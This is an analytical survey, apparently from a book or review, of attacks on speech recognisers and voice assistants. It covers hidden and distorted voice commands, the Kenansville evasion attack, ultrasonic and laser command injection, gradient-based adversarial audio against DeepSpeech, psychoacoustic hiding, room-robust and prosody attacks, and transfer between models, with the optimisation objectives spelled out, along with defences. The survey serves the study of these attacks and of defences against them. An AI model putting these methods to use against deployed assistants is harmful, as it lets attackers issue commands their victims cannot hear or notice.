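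In 2015, Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues asked in *Cocaine Noodles* whether a phone could recognise a command in a sound that its owner would dismiss as noise. In their main scenario, a loudspeaker in a lift plays such a sound, and the passengers' phones open a page that installs malware. Other commands could send text messages to a premium-rate number or switch every phone within earshot to airplane mode. The damage depends on what the assistant can do, and assistants at the time could do fairly little compared with later audio-language models, which followed open-ended spoken instructions.

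### Commands that people hear as noise

The title *Cocaine Noodles* comes from a phrase that Google Now often misheard as "OK Google". The attack exploits the information that feature extraction discards. Software computes the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients of an ordinary spoken command, then runs the calculation backwards to produce a new waveform. Because many waveforms share the same coefficients, the software fills in the missing detail with noise. The new sound keeps most of the features a recogniser measures but loses much of what people listen for. Vaidya and colleagues adjusted four settings, such as the length of the frames and the number of coefficients, until the sound was about as distorted as it could be and still be recognised by the software.

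Two of the researchers listened to about 500 candidates each. They kept 105 and favoured those that online listeners found hardest to understand. All the commands they selected worked on a Samsung phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeakers in a fairly quiet room. More than 95% of listeners transcribed the original "OK Google" perfectly, but most failed to understand the distorted version. Listeners did better with "show facebook.com" than with "open xkcd.com", probably because "facebook.com" is easier to guess.

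Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, included all four of the earlier researchers and ran two quite different experiments.

The black-box experiment repeated the earlier method against Google's updated recogniser under harder conditions. The loudspeakers stood about three metres from an iPhone and an Android phone, and other loudspeakers played noise recorded in places such as a casino and a shopping mall.

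| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, distorted | Listeners, normal | Listeners, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK Google | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| Turn on airplane mode | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| Call 911 | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The attack clearly worked for "OK Google" but failed for "Call 911", which the distortion made harder for the phones to recognise and, if anything, easier for people to understand. Carlini and colleagues had chosen a version they found unintelligible, but they already knew the words, so it is hard to judge what a stranger would hear. The paid listeners could replay each recording, so a distracted phone owner would probably understand less than they did. The phones could not recognise speech from more than about 3.5 metres away.

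### A gradient attack without a neural network

The white-box experiment targeted a different system, the open-source recogniser CMU Sphinx. Sphinx computes 13 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients per frame and adds their first and second rates of change, for a total of 39 numbers. Its acoustic model, a mixture of eight Gaussians, then gives the probability of those numbers for each state of a hidden Markov model. The system contained no neural network, although the 2020 survey by Abdullah and colleagues mistakenly lists it as a recurrent neural network.

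The attacker knows every parameter and builds a command frame by frame:

1. Convert the phrase into phonemes, and the phonemes into a sequence of hidden Markov states.
2. For the next state, take the centres of its eight bell curves as possible targets. The features at a centre are the most probable ones under that curve.
3. Find the 13 coefficients whose values and rates of change together best fit one of these targets. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution.
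4. Search for a piece of waveform that has those coefficients.

The last step uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the samples in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If $x$ is the frame and $y$ the target, the quantity to reduce is

$$\|\text{MFCC}(x)-y\|^2$$

Each frame has 410 samples and shares 250 of them with the frame before, so the search can change only the remaining 160.

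A simpler version of the attack, which used gradient descent to match the features of an ordinary recording, worked no better than the black-box method. The attack improved when it targeted the Gaussian mixtures and hidden Markov states directly, which let the attacker choose features that no speaker would produce. Carlini and colleagues also allowed only about four frames per phoneme, where normal speech might have a dozen, because a hidden Markov model is less sensitive than a human listener to how long each sound lasts.

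Sphinx could not recognise the first commands when a loudspeaker played them. Carlini and colleagues then made playback through the loudspeaker and recording by the microphone part of the search, and after each playback shifted the target by the error they had measured. One command took 32 hours to produce and worked only with that loudspeaker. Sphinx recognised it in 82 of 100 playbacks at half a metre. Of 377 transcriptions by listeners, one captured the meaning of the command. When Carlini and colleagues placed a hidden command between two ordinary sentences, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it.

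The attack on Sphinx is direct evidence that gradient attacks on speech systems don't need a neural network. The method partly resembles the 1999 synthesiser of Masuko and colleagues, which produced the most probable features under a model of the victim's speech. But the attack on Sphinx used Sphinx's own model, and its output didn't have to sound like speech.

The commands sounded like white noise. Carlini and colleagues did not know whether a command could be hidden in music, and they left neural recognisers to future work. Their experiment shows that Sphinx, a Gaussian mixture recogniser, can recognise a command in noise, but not whether small optimised changes to an ordinary recording, which researchers later used against neural recognisers, would also have worked on it.

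### Altering sound without studying the model

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, did without gradients. They started from a recording that recognisers already understood and altered it in four ways that speech systems mostly ignore:

- **Reversal of short stretches.** Feature extraction keeps the strength of each frequency and discards its phase. The four samples 1, 2, 3, 4 have frequency strengths of 10, 2.83, 2 and 2.83. Played backwards, as 4, 3, 2, 1, they have exactly the same strengths.
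- **Random phase.** A Fourier transform gives a complex number for each frequency. The values $3+4i$ and $5+0i$ both have a magnitude of 5, so an attacker can swap one for the other.
- **High tones.** Loud tones above 8,000 hertz distract a listener, and the recogniser's first filter removes them.
- **Speed.** Recognisers can follow speech that is uncomfortably fast for people.

The match is exact in the reversal example only because the reversed stretch covers the whole transform. The most distorted commands that systems still recognised were made by reversing stretches of about one millisecond. These stretches are far shorter than a recogniser's 20-millisecond frame, so the commands' features resembled those of the original but were not identical. No system recognised anything made with shorter stretches.

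For each of the twelve systems in the study, the attack's search found at least one working version of every phrase. Against commercial services, this took fewer than ten queries. The five systems with known designs are the most useful for judging whether neural networks matter. Three used neural networks and two (Sphinx and one version of Kaldi) combined hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures, but the same alterations worked on both kinds.

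There is less evidence from tests over the air. Abdullah and colleagues tested seven recognisers in 2019 from a distance of one foot, but neither of the Gaussian mixture systems was among them. Google's and Microsoft's services recognised four commands out of four, IBM's three and Wit.ai's two. Although the attack targets feature extraction, the model must still be able to recognise the audio, and a neural version of Kaldi recognised none of the first set of recordings. It needed less distorted ones, possibly because its training data contained little noise.

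Two of the twelve systems were Microsoft speaker recognition services, and both still attributed the distorted recordings to the original speakers. An attacker needs a recording of the victim that the system would accept even without the distortion, so this is a replay attack that uses a distorted recording.

Abdullah and colleagues ran no listening test in 2019. They argued that online tests don't control for age, first language or audio equipment, and relied instead on published research about hearing. Online tests are crude, but the "Call 911" result shows how wrong researchers can be about their own recordings. The paper's evidence that people did not understand the commands is much weaker than its evidence that machines did.

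### Speech that recognisers get wrong

The "Kenansville" attack has the opposite aim and suits the caller in the no-box example, who wants the other person to understand her but the surveillance system to transcribe her incorrectly. Software measures the strength of every frequency component in her speech, deletes those below a threshold, and converts the rest back into sound. To find the smallest change that works, it raises the threshold if the transcript is still correct and lowers it if the transcript is wrong. Each query halves the range of possible thresholds, so 15 queries are enough to choose among 32,768 settings.

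As an invented example, suppose a frame has components of strength 10, 6 and 3 at low frequencies and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 at high ones. A threshold of 1 deletes the three high-frequency components. Energy is the square of strength, so this removes 0.93 of 145.93 units, or about 0.6%, which people may hardly notice. But feature extraction takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. If the weak components have a band to themselves, that band's log energy falls from −0.07 to −9.2, assuming the software replaces zero with 0.0001, while the loud band's stays the same. The logarithm is probably only part of the explanation, because the transcript changes only if the model also depends on these faint details.

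The 2020 survey by Abdullah and colleagues lists Kenansville as the only attack that needs no knowledge of the target, and the only one at the time to survive the telephone network. The attack worked on six systems, including some that identify speakers, and took seconds to compute. A caller can tune its threshold on a recogniser she has access to and rely on the attack transferring to one she does not. She cannot choose what the wrong transcript will say, so the attack is useless for giving commands.

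Kenansville is often a good example of an attack that needs no knowledge of a neural network, but it is weaker evidence that the attack would work on a system without one, because the survey lists its targets only as recurrent networks or unknown designs.

### Commands that people cannot hear

Vaidya and colleagues did not try to make their commands inaudible because they assumed that a recogniser's filters would remove anything outside the range of human speech. Esteves and Kasmi had already used radio signals in 2015 to inject commands silently through the headphone cable of a phone with an FM receiver, though only within about two metres.

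*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) presents a more general attack through the microphone itself. The attacker can study another phone of the same model and place a loudspeaker near the target phone, but cannot touch that phone or ask its owner to do anything. The loudspeaker plays only ultrasound, above 20,000 hertz.

Let $m(t)$ be the waveform of the spoken command and $f_c$ the frequency of an ultrasonic tone, called the carrier. Amplitude modulation varies the strength of the carrier in step with the command:

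$$s_{\text{in}}(t)=\big(1+m(t)\big)\cos(2\pi f_c t)$$

An ideal microphone would output a copy of this sound, which the filter behind it would then remove. Real microphones and amplifiers are slightly non-linear, and their output also contains a small squared term:

$$s_{\text{out}}(t)=A\,s_{\text{in}}(t)+B\,s_{\text{in}}(t)^2$$

Because $\cos^2\alpha=\tfrac12(1+\cos 2\alpha)$, the squared term equals

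$$\frac{B}{2}\big(1+2m(t)+m(t)^2\big)\big(1+\cos(4\pi f_c t)\big)$$

The filter removes everything near $f_c$ and $2f_c$. What remains is

$$\frac{B}{2}+B\,m(t)+\frac{B}{2}m(t)^2$$

The middle term is the command, now at ordinary speech frequencies. If the command is a single tone of 2,000 hertz and the carrier is at 30,000, the air contains only 28,000, 30,000 and 32,000 hertz, which nobody can hear. The microphone's output also contains the differences between these frequencies, which are the original tone at 2,000 hertz and a false one at 4,000 hertz with a quarter of its amplitude. The filter doesn't remove these tones because they are already at audible frequencies when they leave the microphone.

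Zhang and colleagues confirmed the effect with two common types of microphone and then tested seven recognition systems on 16 devices. Inaudible commands started a FaceTime call on an iPhone, switched a phone to airplane mode and changed the navigation in an Audi. Siri was harder to activate than the Amazon Echo because it accepted "Hey Siri" only from the phone's owner. An attacker's "Hey Siri" therefore had to sound like the owner, but Siri typically accepted the commands that followed in any voice.

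Song and Mittal, at Princeton, independently discovered much the same attack. They report in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) that it worked every time on an Android phone three metres away and 80% of the time on an Amazon Echo two metres away.

Playing the ultrasound louder does not extend the range very far because, as *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) explains, loudspeakers are non-linear too. At high power, a loudspeaker produces its own squared term, which makes the command audible to people in the room. Roy and colleagues divided the signal among many loudspeakers so that none of them produced audible speech. According to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), this attack reached assistants including Alexa from up to 7.6 metres away.

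Light Commands uses a laser instead of sound. The attacker points the laser at the microphone and varies its brightness to match the waveform of a command. The microphone converts the changing light into an electrical signal, much as it would changing air pressure. The attack needs no squared term because the brightness follows the command directly. The attacker must have an unobstructed line to the microphone. The 2020 survey reports a range of about 110 metres and lists four vulnerable systems. An attacker could therefore stand outside the building and aim through a window, which would stop most ultrasound.

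### Which part of the system fails

| Attack | Part it exploits | Evidence that it works without a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine Noodles | Feature extraction | None directly, as Google did not disclose the recogniser's design |
| Hidden Voice Commands, white-box | Feature extraction and acoustic model | The target was a Gaussian mixture system |
| Distorted commands of 2019 | Filtering and feature extraction | Two of the twelve targets were Gaussian mixture systems |
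| Kenansville | Feature extraction, and probably the model | None |
| DolphinAttack | Microphone | The command is at speech frequencies before any model receives it |
| Light Commands | Microphone | As for DolphinAttack |

The case is strongest for the two microphone attacks. A 1990s recogniser connected to the same microphone would receive the same recording and would transcribe the command if it were able to recognise it. Among the other attacks, the 2019 one has the best experimental support, because the same alterations worked on old and new models.

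These attacks appeared in the same years as neural recognisers, but the devices may explain the timing better than the models do. Attackers had little to gain from sending ultrasonic commands to a dictation program. Neural networks made the attacks more useful indirectly, by making recognition good enough for people to let phones and smart speakers act on it. They may also have made recognisers more tolerant of distorted speech, though none of these studies measured that separately.

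### Defences

In 2016, Carlini and colleagues knew of no device that defended against hidden commands. The simplest defence they considered was a beep, vibration or light whenever the assistant accepts a command. This is easy to add, but people learn to ignore it, and Vaidya and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can drown out a spoken reply with noise. Asking the user to solve an audio puzzle was also a weak defence, because Google's recogniser perfectly transcribed more than two thirds of the challenges from one popular puzzle system and more than half from another.

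A filter that randomly deletes a few audio samples gave some protection, because distorted commands are already close to the limit of what a recogniser can understand. Keeping 92% of the samples reduced correct transcription of distorted commands from 41.7% to 26.6% and barely affected normal speech. Keeping 80% reduced it to 7.5%, but accuracy on normal speech fell by about 14%. Carlini and colleagues describe the filter as "effectively eliminating" hidden commands, which overstates its effect at 92%, the setting users could tolerate.

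Their classifier, a simple logistic regression, caught 99.8% of the black-box commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of normal ones. It caught only 69% of the white-box commands, which it had not seen in training. They did not test the classifier against commands designed to evade it. Early detectors of synthetic speech had also struggled with unfamiliar attacks.

In 2019, Abdullah and colleagues tested a standard algorithm for separating speech from noise, and it classified the distorted commands as speech in all 36 recordings. In their 2020 survey, they also argued against training recognisers on attack recordings. If an attack and a genuine command produce almost the same features, the model has little basis for distinguishing them, and the training may just make it less accurate.

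A more promising approach is to detect whether a command came from a loudspeaker. Loudspeakers produce sound between 20 and 60 hertz, below the range of most voices. Blue and colleagues built a detector that uses this difference. It worked at up to five metres and, according to the 2020 survey, even against attackers who knew about it. It would also block harmless commands from a recording or a television, which is usually what the owner wants. It does not protect against the Kenansville attack over the telephone, for which the survey found no defence.

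Manufacturers can defend against ultrasonic attacks by building microphones that suppress high frequencies before the squared term arises. Zhang and colleagues recommend redesigning the hardware, and also showed that a support vector machine could detect their attack from the recording. Detection may work because the term $\tfrac{B}{2}m(t)^2$ in the derivation adds a faint, distorted copy of the command to the recovered signal. An opaque cover over the microphone would block a direct laser beam. A device with several microphones could also check that all of them picked up the command, because sound reaches them all and a narrow beam usually doesn't.

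How well these defences protect an assistant in 2025 or 2026 is uncertain, because the measurements come from devices and services of 2015 to 2020. A company can quickly replace the recognition model on its servers, but it cannot change the microphones in devices it has already sold. Software detectors could protect those devices sooner than new hardware could. Attacks on feature extraction are harder to predict, because many recent recognisers still begin with mel-band energies, but a new model may tolerate more or less distortion than the old one. Requiring a PIN or an on-screen confirmation for payments and door locks works however the command was delivered, but makes voice control less convenient.

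## Adversarial audio against end-to-end speech recognition (2017–2026)

The hidden commands that Carlini and colleagues optimised against Sphinx in 2016 sounded like white noise. To make adversarial audio, an attacker can instead start from an ordinary recording and change it so little that people still hear the original words, while the recogniser outputs a sentence the attacker chose.

To compute such a change, the attacker has to know how each sample of the recording affects the output. In an end-to-end recogniser, every step from the waveform to the letter probabilities is differentiable, so software can calculate how a very small change to any sample would change the probabilities. Developers rely on this during training, when backpropagation computes how the error would respond to a change in each of the network's weights and the training software adjusts the weights accordingly. The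 attacker continues the same calculation back to the waveform and adjusts the recording instead of the weights. One pass computes the effect of each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio. Only the last step, in which beam search picks a text, is not differentiable, and the attacker can work with the probabilities that precede it.

### Why tiny changes add up

A hypothetical recogniser only has to tell "lock" from "open". It multiplies each of 16,000 audio samples by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and outputs "open" if the total exceeds a threshold. An attacker raises or lowers each sample by 0.001.

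- If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel out. The score moves by an amount with a standard deviation of $0.01\times0.001\times\sqrt{16{,}000}\approx0.0013$.
- If each change has the same sign as its weight, nothing cancels. The score rises by $16{,}000\times0.01\times0.001=0.16$.

The aligned change is as loud as the random noise but moves the score about 126 times as far. If the original recording scores 0.1 below the threshold, the aligned change will always turn "lock" into "open", while random noise of this size practically never will.

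Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial images by arguing that a network is roughly linear close to any given input, so the gradient acts like the weights of a linear model. Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested this argument on speech in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. They moved every audio sample by the same amount in the direction that should bring the transcript closer to a chosen sentence. The error fell quickly at first, then levelled off well before the recogniser output the sentence. A single step could make the transcript wrong, but could not produce a particular text. They attributed this to the mel-frequency feature calculation and the network's many layers, which make the output far from linear over longer distances. An attacker who wants a particular text therefore has to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

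### The attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which computes mel-frequency features 50 times a second and feeds them to a recurrent neural network trained with connectionist temporal classification. They assumed a white-box attacker who feeds audio directly to the system, without playing it through a speaker. They counted an attempt as successful only if the transcript matched the target phrase exactly.

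They measured the loudness of a change $\delta$ relative to the recording $x$ by comparing the largest samples of each, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)=20\log_{10}\max_i|\delta_i|-20\log_{10}\max_i|x_i|$$

If the recording peaks at 10,000 and the largest change is 282, the result is −31 dB.

Ideally, the attacker would minimise this number on condition that the transcript equals the target sentence $t$. But the condition is either true or false, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with the error that developers minimise when they train the recogniser:

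$$\ell(x+\delta,t)=-\log P(t\mid x+\delta)$$

Here $P$ is the total probability of all alignments that give the text $t$. In the earlier example with two time steps, the text "a" had a probability of 0.64, which makes the loss 0.45. If a change to the recording raises the probability of the letter "a" from 0.4 to 0.5 at both steps, the probability of the text rises to 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.29.

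The full problem is then to

$$\text{minimise}\;\;\|\delta\|^2+c\,\ell(x+\delta,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

The first term keeps the change small overall, $c$ sets how much the target sentence counts, and $\tau$ caps the largest change to any sample. Carlini and Wagner used a cap because a search that minimises the largest change directly often oscillates around a solution without settling. The software works in rounds:

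1. Set $\tau$ high enough that a solution is easy to find.
2. Run the recogniser on $x+\delta$ and compute the gradient of the objective, back through the network and the feature extraction to every sample.
3. Adjust $\delta$ with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and repeat until the recogniser outputs the target.
4. Lower $\tau$ and continue from there, until no solution turns up or the search has used 5,000 iterations.

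The search covers the whole recording at once, whereas the attack on Sphinx had built its commands frame by frame.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and chose ten wrong target sentences at random for each. The attack produced the exact target sentence in all 1,000 cases, with a mean distortion of −31 dB. Generating one example took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per example when they generated ten in parallel.

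They then reduced the loudness further. The training loss has a drawback for an attacker, because it keeps rewarding changes that make an already correct letter more certain. If the target is "ABCD" and the transcript is "ABCX", only the last letter matters. The improved loss compares the score $y_t$ of the wanted letter in each frame with the best score of any other letter:

$$\max\Big(\max_{t'\neq t}y_{t'}-y_t,\;0\Big)$$

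The formula in the paper reverses the two scores, contradicting the paper's explanation. If the scores are 0.45 for "X" and 0.30 for "D", the loss is 0.15. Once "D" scores higher, the loss is zero and the search stops adjusting that frame. The mean change fell to −38 dB, but these examples worked reliably only against a decoder that takes the most likely symbol at every step. With beam search, the transcript often came close to the target without matching it.

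| Task | Mean change | Largest change if the recording peaks at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to another sentence | −31 dB | 282 |
| The same, simple decoder only | −38 dB | 126 |
| Speech to text at 50 letters a second | −18 dB | 1,259 |
| Classical music to a sentence | −20 dB | 1,000 |
| Speech to silence | below −45 dB | under 56 |

Deleting speech is easier than creating it. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why long recordings are easier to attack than short ones, because the attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit and keep those that do.

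Carlini and Wagner compared −31 dB to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and someone talking. That figure is an average, and 95% of the examples fell between −15 and −45 dB. At −15 dB, the largest change reaches 18% of the recording's peak, which people would probably notice. The measure also compares only the loudest samples, so a faint hiss gets the same value whether it coincides with a shout or fills a pause. They invited readers to listen to the examples but did not run a listening test.

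A year earlier, Cissé, Adi and colleagues had attacked speech recognition with a method called Houdini (2017). According to Carlini and Wagner, it could only target phrases that sounded similar to the original. The Houdini team had concluded that targeted attacks were "much more challenging" on speech than on images. The success against DeepSpeech suggests that the obstacle was mostly the optimisation method.

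An end-to-end recogniser was convenient for the attacker but not essential. Two of the attacks described below, psychoacoustic hiding and CommanderSong, targeted Kaldi's hybrids of neural networks and hidden Markov models. Nobody in this line of work tried equally small changes on a recogniser with no neural network, so the question left by the Sphinx experiment remained unanswered.

### Hiding the change under louder sounds

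A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible if the two are close together in pitch and time. This effect, called masking, lets an attacker hide changes under louder sounds in the recording. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues took this approach in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018). *SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes their method as using a model of human hearing thresholds to lower the added signal.

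One way to write the idea is as a penalty. Let $H_{k,n}$ be the level below which people cannot hear an added sound at frequency $k$ in frame $n$, given everything else in the recording, and let $D_{k,n}$ be the level of the change there. The attacker adds

$$\sum_{k,n}\max\big(0,\;D_{k,n}-H_{k,n}\big)$$

to the quantity to be minimised. Suppose the speech has a strong component at 1,000 hertz that hides anything below 45 dB at 1,100 hertz and anything below 10 dB at 4,000 hertz. (These numbers are invented.) A change of 30 dB costs nothing at 1,100 hertz, but exceeds the threshold by 20 dB at 4,000. A cap on the largest sample would treat the two alike.

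*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) also used psychoacoustics and built directly on the attack on DeepSpeech. But inaudible changes tend to be fragile. Abdullah and colleagues noted in their 2020 survey that psychoacoustic attacks aim for changes people can't perceive, not for a transcript the recogniser is confident about. The resulting recordings lie only just on the attacker's side of the boundary between two transcripts, so a little noise or compression can push them back across it.

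### Loudspeakers and rooms

Carlini and Wagner's recordings stopped working when a loudspeaker played them to a microphone, because echoes disturb the exact pattern of thousands of small changes that the attack depends on.

A room's effect on sound can be summarised by its impulse response, the signal that a microphone would pick up after a single very short click: first the click itself, then its echoes. If $h_k$ is the strength of the echo that arrives $k$ samples late, the microphone receives

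$$y_n=\sum_k h_k\,x_{n-k}$$

Echo can weaken an adversarial pattern. Suppose an attacker adds the changes 1, −1, −1, 1 to four audio samples whose weights are also 1, −1, −1, 1. Without echo, the changes add 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 to the score. If the room adds a single echo, two samples late and half as strong, the microphone receives 1, −1, −0.5, 0.5 over those samples, and the contribution drops to 3. A real room produces thousands of overlapping echoes, and the loudspeaker and microphone also distort the signal. Recognisers can still identify the spoken words because they learn from recordings with echo in them, but this training doesn't protect the attacker's pattern.

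An attacker who knew the room's impulse response could include it in the calculation, since the formula above is differentiable too. But the result might then work only in that room, just as the Sphinx commands worked only with one loudspeaker. The usual remedy is to optimise over many simulated rooms at once:

$$\text{minimise}\;\;\|\delta\|^2+c\cdot\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\ell\big(h^{(r)}*(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

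where $h^{(r)}$ is the impulse response of room $r$ and $*$ stands for the echo formula. Suppose the recogniser outputs the target whenever the loss is below 10. A change that gives losses of 1, 30 and 30 in three rooms works in one of them and has an average of about 20. Another that gives 8, 9 and 9 works in all three, and the search prefers it because its average is lower. The attacker hopes that a change that survives hundreds of simulated rooms will also survive a real one that was not among them. Li and colleagues modelled a room's impulse response in this way to attack a speaker verifier, as Yu and colleagues report.

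The same averaging works for other disturbances. Carlini and Wagner optimised over random noise to make examples that survived it. The change to the audio had to be about 10 dB louder than in ordinary adversarial examples to survive noise, and about 15 dB louder to survive MP3 compression. MP3 is not differentiable, so they computed the gradient as if the compression left the signal unchanged. This makes individual steps slightly wrong, but the errors average out.

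Few attacks had worked across a real room by 2020. The survey by Abdullah and colleagues gives these figures:

| Attack | Attacker | Distance | Cost of one recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong | White-box | 1.5 metres | Not stated |
| Yakura and Sakuma | White-box | 0.5 metres | 18 hours |
| Devil's Whisper | Black-box | 0.05 to 2 metres | 4.6 hours, about 1,500 queries |

The survey's text includes the attack by Qin and colleagues among those that work over the air, but its table lists the attack as over the line only. The table also notes that Qin and colleagues had not tested the attack at a distance and did not expect it to work. The table is probably right, since it includes replies from the researchers who developed the attacks.

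CommanderSong (Yuan and colleagues, 2018) hid commands in songs. Songs are good cover because people expect them to be loud and complicated, and because they give the attacker a reason to play audio in public. To make the commands robust, CommanderSong added random noise during the optimisation, which is simpler than simulating rooms.

Devil's Whisper (Chen and colleagues, 2020) was the first optimised attack in the survey to reach commercial devices over the air without access to their models. The survey classes it as a black-box attack and also as one that computes gradients from a model's weights. Both can be true only if the weights belong to a substitute for the hidden model. The attacker then queries the real device to check whether an example computed on the substitute also works there.

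Even so, the survey found that, over the air, most attacks that sound clean to people needed white-box knowledge and physical access to the victim's audio equipment, took hours to compute, had a short range and failed in background noise. Ultrasonic commands had a similar range but did not need that knowledge, access or computation.

### Changing the rhythm instead of the samples

All the attacks above add something to the recording that can leave traces. SMACK (Yu et al., 2023) instead changes the prosody of the speech, meaning its pitch, loudness and syllable length. A person hears the same sentence delivered slightly differently, but the recogniser transcribes it as something else.

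This search is hard because a syllable has only one length and one pitch contour to adjust, and extreme values sound unnatural, whereas an attacker who adds noise can set each of 16,000 samples a second separately. Yu and colleagues use a neural speech generator that takes the original recording and a list of prosody settings and produces the altered speech. A genetic algorithm searches for promising settings, and can lengthen or shorten the list to suit the sentence. A second stage refines the best candidates by estimating gradients from the outputs. Because recognisers tend to confuse words that sound alike, the search scores transcripts higher when their phonemes are close to the target's, even if no word is right yet.

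Yu and colleagues, who could see only the transcripts, attacked five speech recognisers and report a mean success rate of 84.9%. They also attacked two speaker recognition systems. Three of the seven systems were commercial products. The attack worked over the air at various distances and noise levels, probably because echoes hardly affect the length of a syllable. In a study with 168 participants, most found the altered speech more natural than the output of two conventional attacks.

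SMACK stretches the definition of adversarial audio because people may well notice the unusual delivery. They have no reason to suspect it, though, since speakers vary their delivery all the time. The attacker's own neural network matters most here, because without a good speech generator, an attacker could not vary prosody this finely and keep the speech natural.

### Do attacks transfer from one recogniser to another?

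Companies rarely publish the models behind their voice assistants. An attacker who can't see a model, and doesn't want to send it thousands of queries, needs adversarial examples computed on one recogniser to work on another. Adversarial images often transfer this way, and Carlini and Wagner left open the question of whether adversarial audio does too.

Abdullah and colleagues tested whether adversarial recordings transfer between models under conditions that strongly favored the attacker. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed that determines the network's initial weights. They picked 98 recordings that all the copies transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's method to alter them so that a copy would transcribe them as one of eleven phrases, such as "open the door" and "text mom i need money". This produced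 17,243 recordings that fooled the copy used to compute them. None transferred to another copy, and the attacker's phrase was not even among the ten most likely transcripts.

They then trained another nine copies with an identical seed, and again nothing transferred. Graphics cards do not always add numbers in the same order, and the resulting rounding differences apparently made each copy a slightly different model. A second attack method, which aims for high confidence and tolerates louder changes, gave the same result with 239,968 recordings.

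Adversarial examples did transfer when the target was nearly the original sentence. Abdullah and colleagues used the recogniser's second-ranked transcription as the target (for "Mary had a little lamb", something like "Mary belittled a lamb"), and 6.5% of the quieter examples and 40% of the louder ones transferred. With the third-ranked transcription, 3% and 31% transferred.

The large totals make this evidence look stronger than it is, because all the examples came from the same 98 recordings and a single kind of recogniser. Still, it is striking that no example transferred between near-identical copies. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) also found only limited transfer between DeepSpeech and a newer transformer model.

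The survey discusses one partial exception, CommanderSong, whose songs transferred from Kaldi to the Chinese service iFlytek but not to DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues suspected that iFlytek had fine-tuned a public Kaldi model (trained it further on its own data), and that fine-tuning leaves a model's weak points largely in place. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), a rival survey, disputes this emphasis on similar models. It attributes the transfer to the random noise in CommanderSong's optimisation, and suggests that Abdullah and colleagues' examples were too closely fitted to one copy of DeepSpeech to work on any other.

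Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, found evidence for both explanations. They studied recognisers with self-supervised pretraining, which first learn from large amounts of speech without transcripts, typically by predicting hidden parts of the recording, and only then learn to output text. Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT are two well-known families of this kind. The attack differed from Carlini and Wagner's in several ways that favoured transfer:

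- It minimised the combined loss of two recognisers, a large Wav2Vec2 and a large HuBERT.
- It kept dropout switched on, so that random parts of each network were missing at every step and the attack could not depend on any of them.
- It ran for 10,000 steps and kept the version that worked best on a third recogniser.

The researchers made 85 examples, with the added noise 30 dB below the speech, and tried them on twelve other recognisers.

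| Recognisers | Number | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, pretrained on similar data | 6 | 50–81% |
| Self-supervised, pretrained on other data | 2 | about 20% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6–8% |

These percentages are one minus the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the target. If the recogniser gets four words of a five-word target right and one wrong, the score is 80%, although the command may be useless. Abdullah and colleagues had counted only exact matches, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, a partial match of 81% differs greatly from the earlier finding that the target was not even among the top ten transcripts.

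To isolate the cause, Olivier and colleagues trained Wav2Vec2 networks without pretraining. When they tested examples computed on one network against another, the resulting transcripts matched 19% to 23% of the target's letters, about what two unrelated sentences have in common. Pretraining was necessary for transfer, and dropout did not help without it.

Olivier and colleagues argue that an attack with a more exact target needs the two networks to have more exploitable features in common. In a side experiment, an attack that only had to put the word "But" in front of the correct transcript transferred between separately trained recognisers 18% of the time. Producing a whole sentence of the attacker's choice requires many more shared features. Because speech is full of redundant cues, a network can learn transcription alone in many different ways. A network that has to predict the sound itself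 needs to learn nearly all of these cues, so two such networks end up more alike. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure the overlap of features directly.

If they are right, older recognisers could not have had this weakness, because it comes from a training method that only neural networks use.

Studies from 2026 examine the practical case that Abdullah and colleagues suspected behind CommanderSong. Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser for their language and keep the result private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) computed attacks on four public models, including two versions of OpenAI's Whisper, and tested them on copies fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Without any queries to the private copies, the attacks raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. (The rate can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can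 output more wrong words than were spoken.) Copies fine-tuned on as much as 1,000 hours of speech were still vulnerable.

The attack was untargeted, so it could ruin a transcript but not insert a command. Ruined transcripts are a much bigger problem for a hospital or court that relies on them than for a smart lock. The result supports the idea that fine-tuned copies inherit the original model's weaknesses, but it doesn't establish what iFlytek had done.

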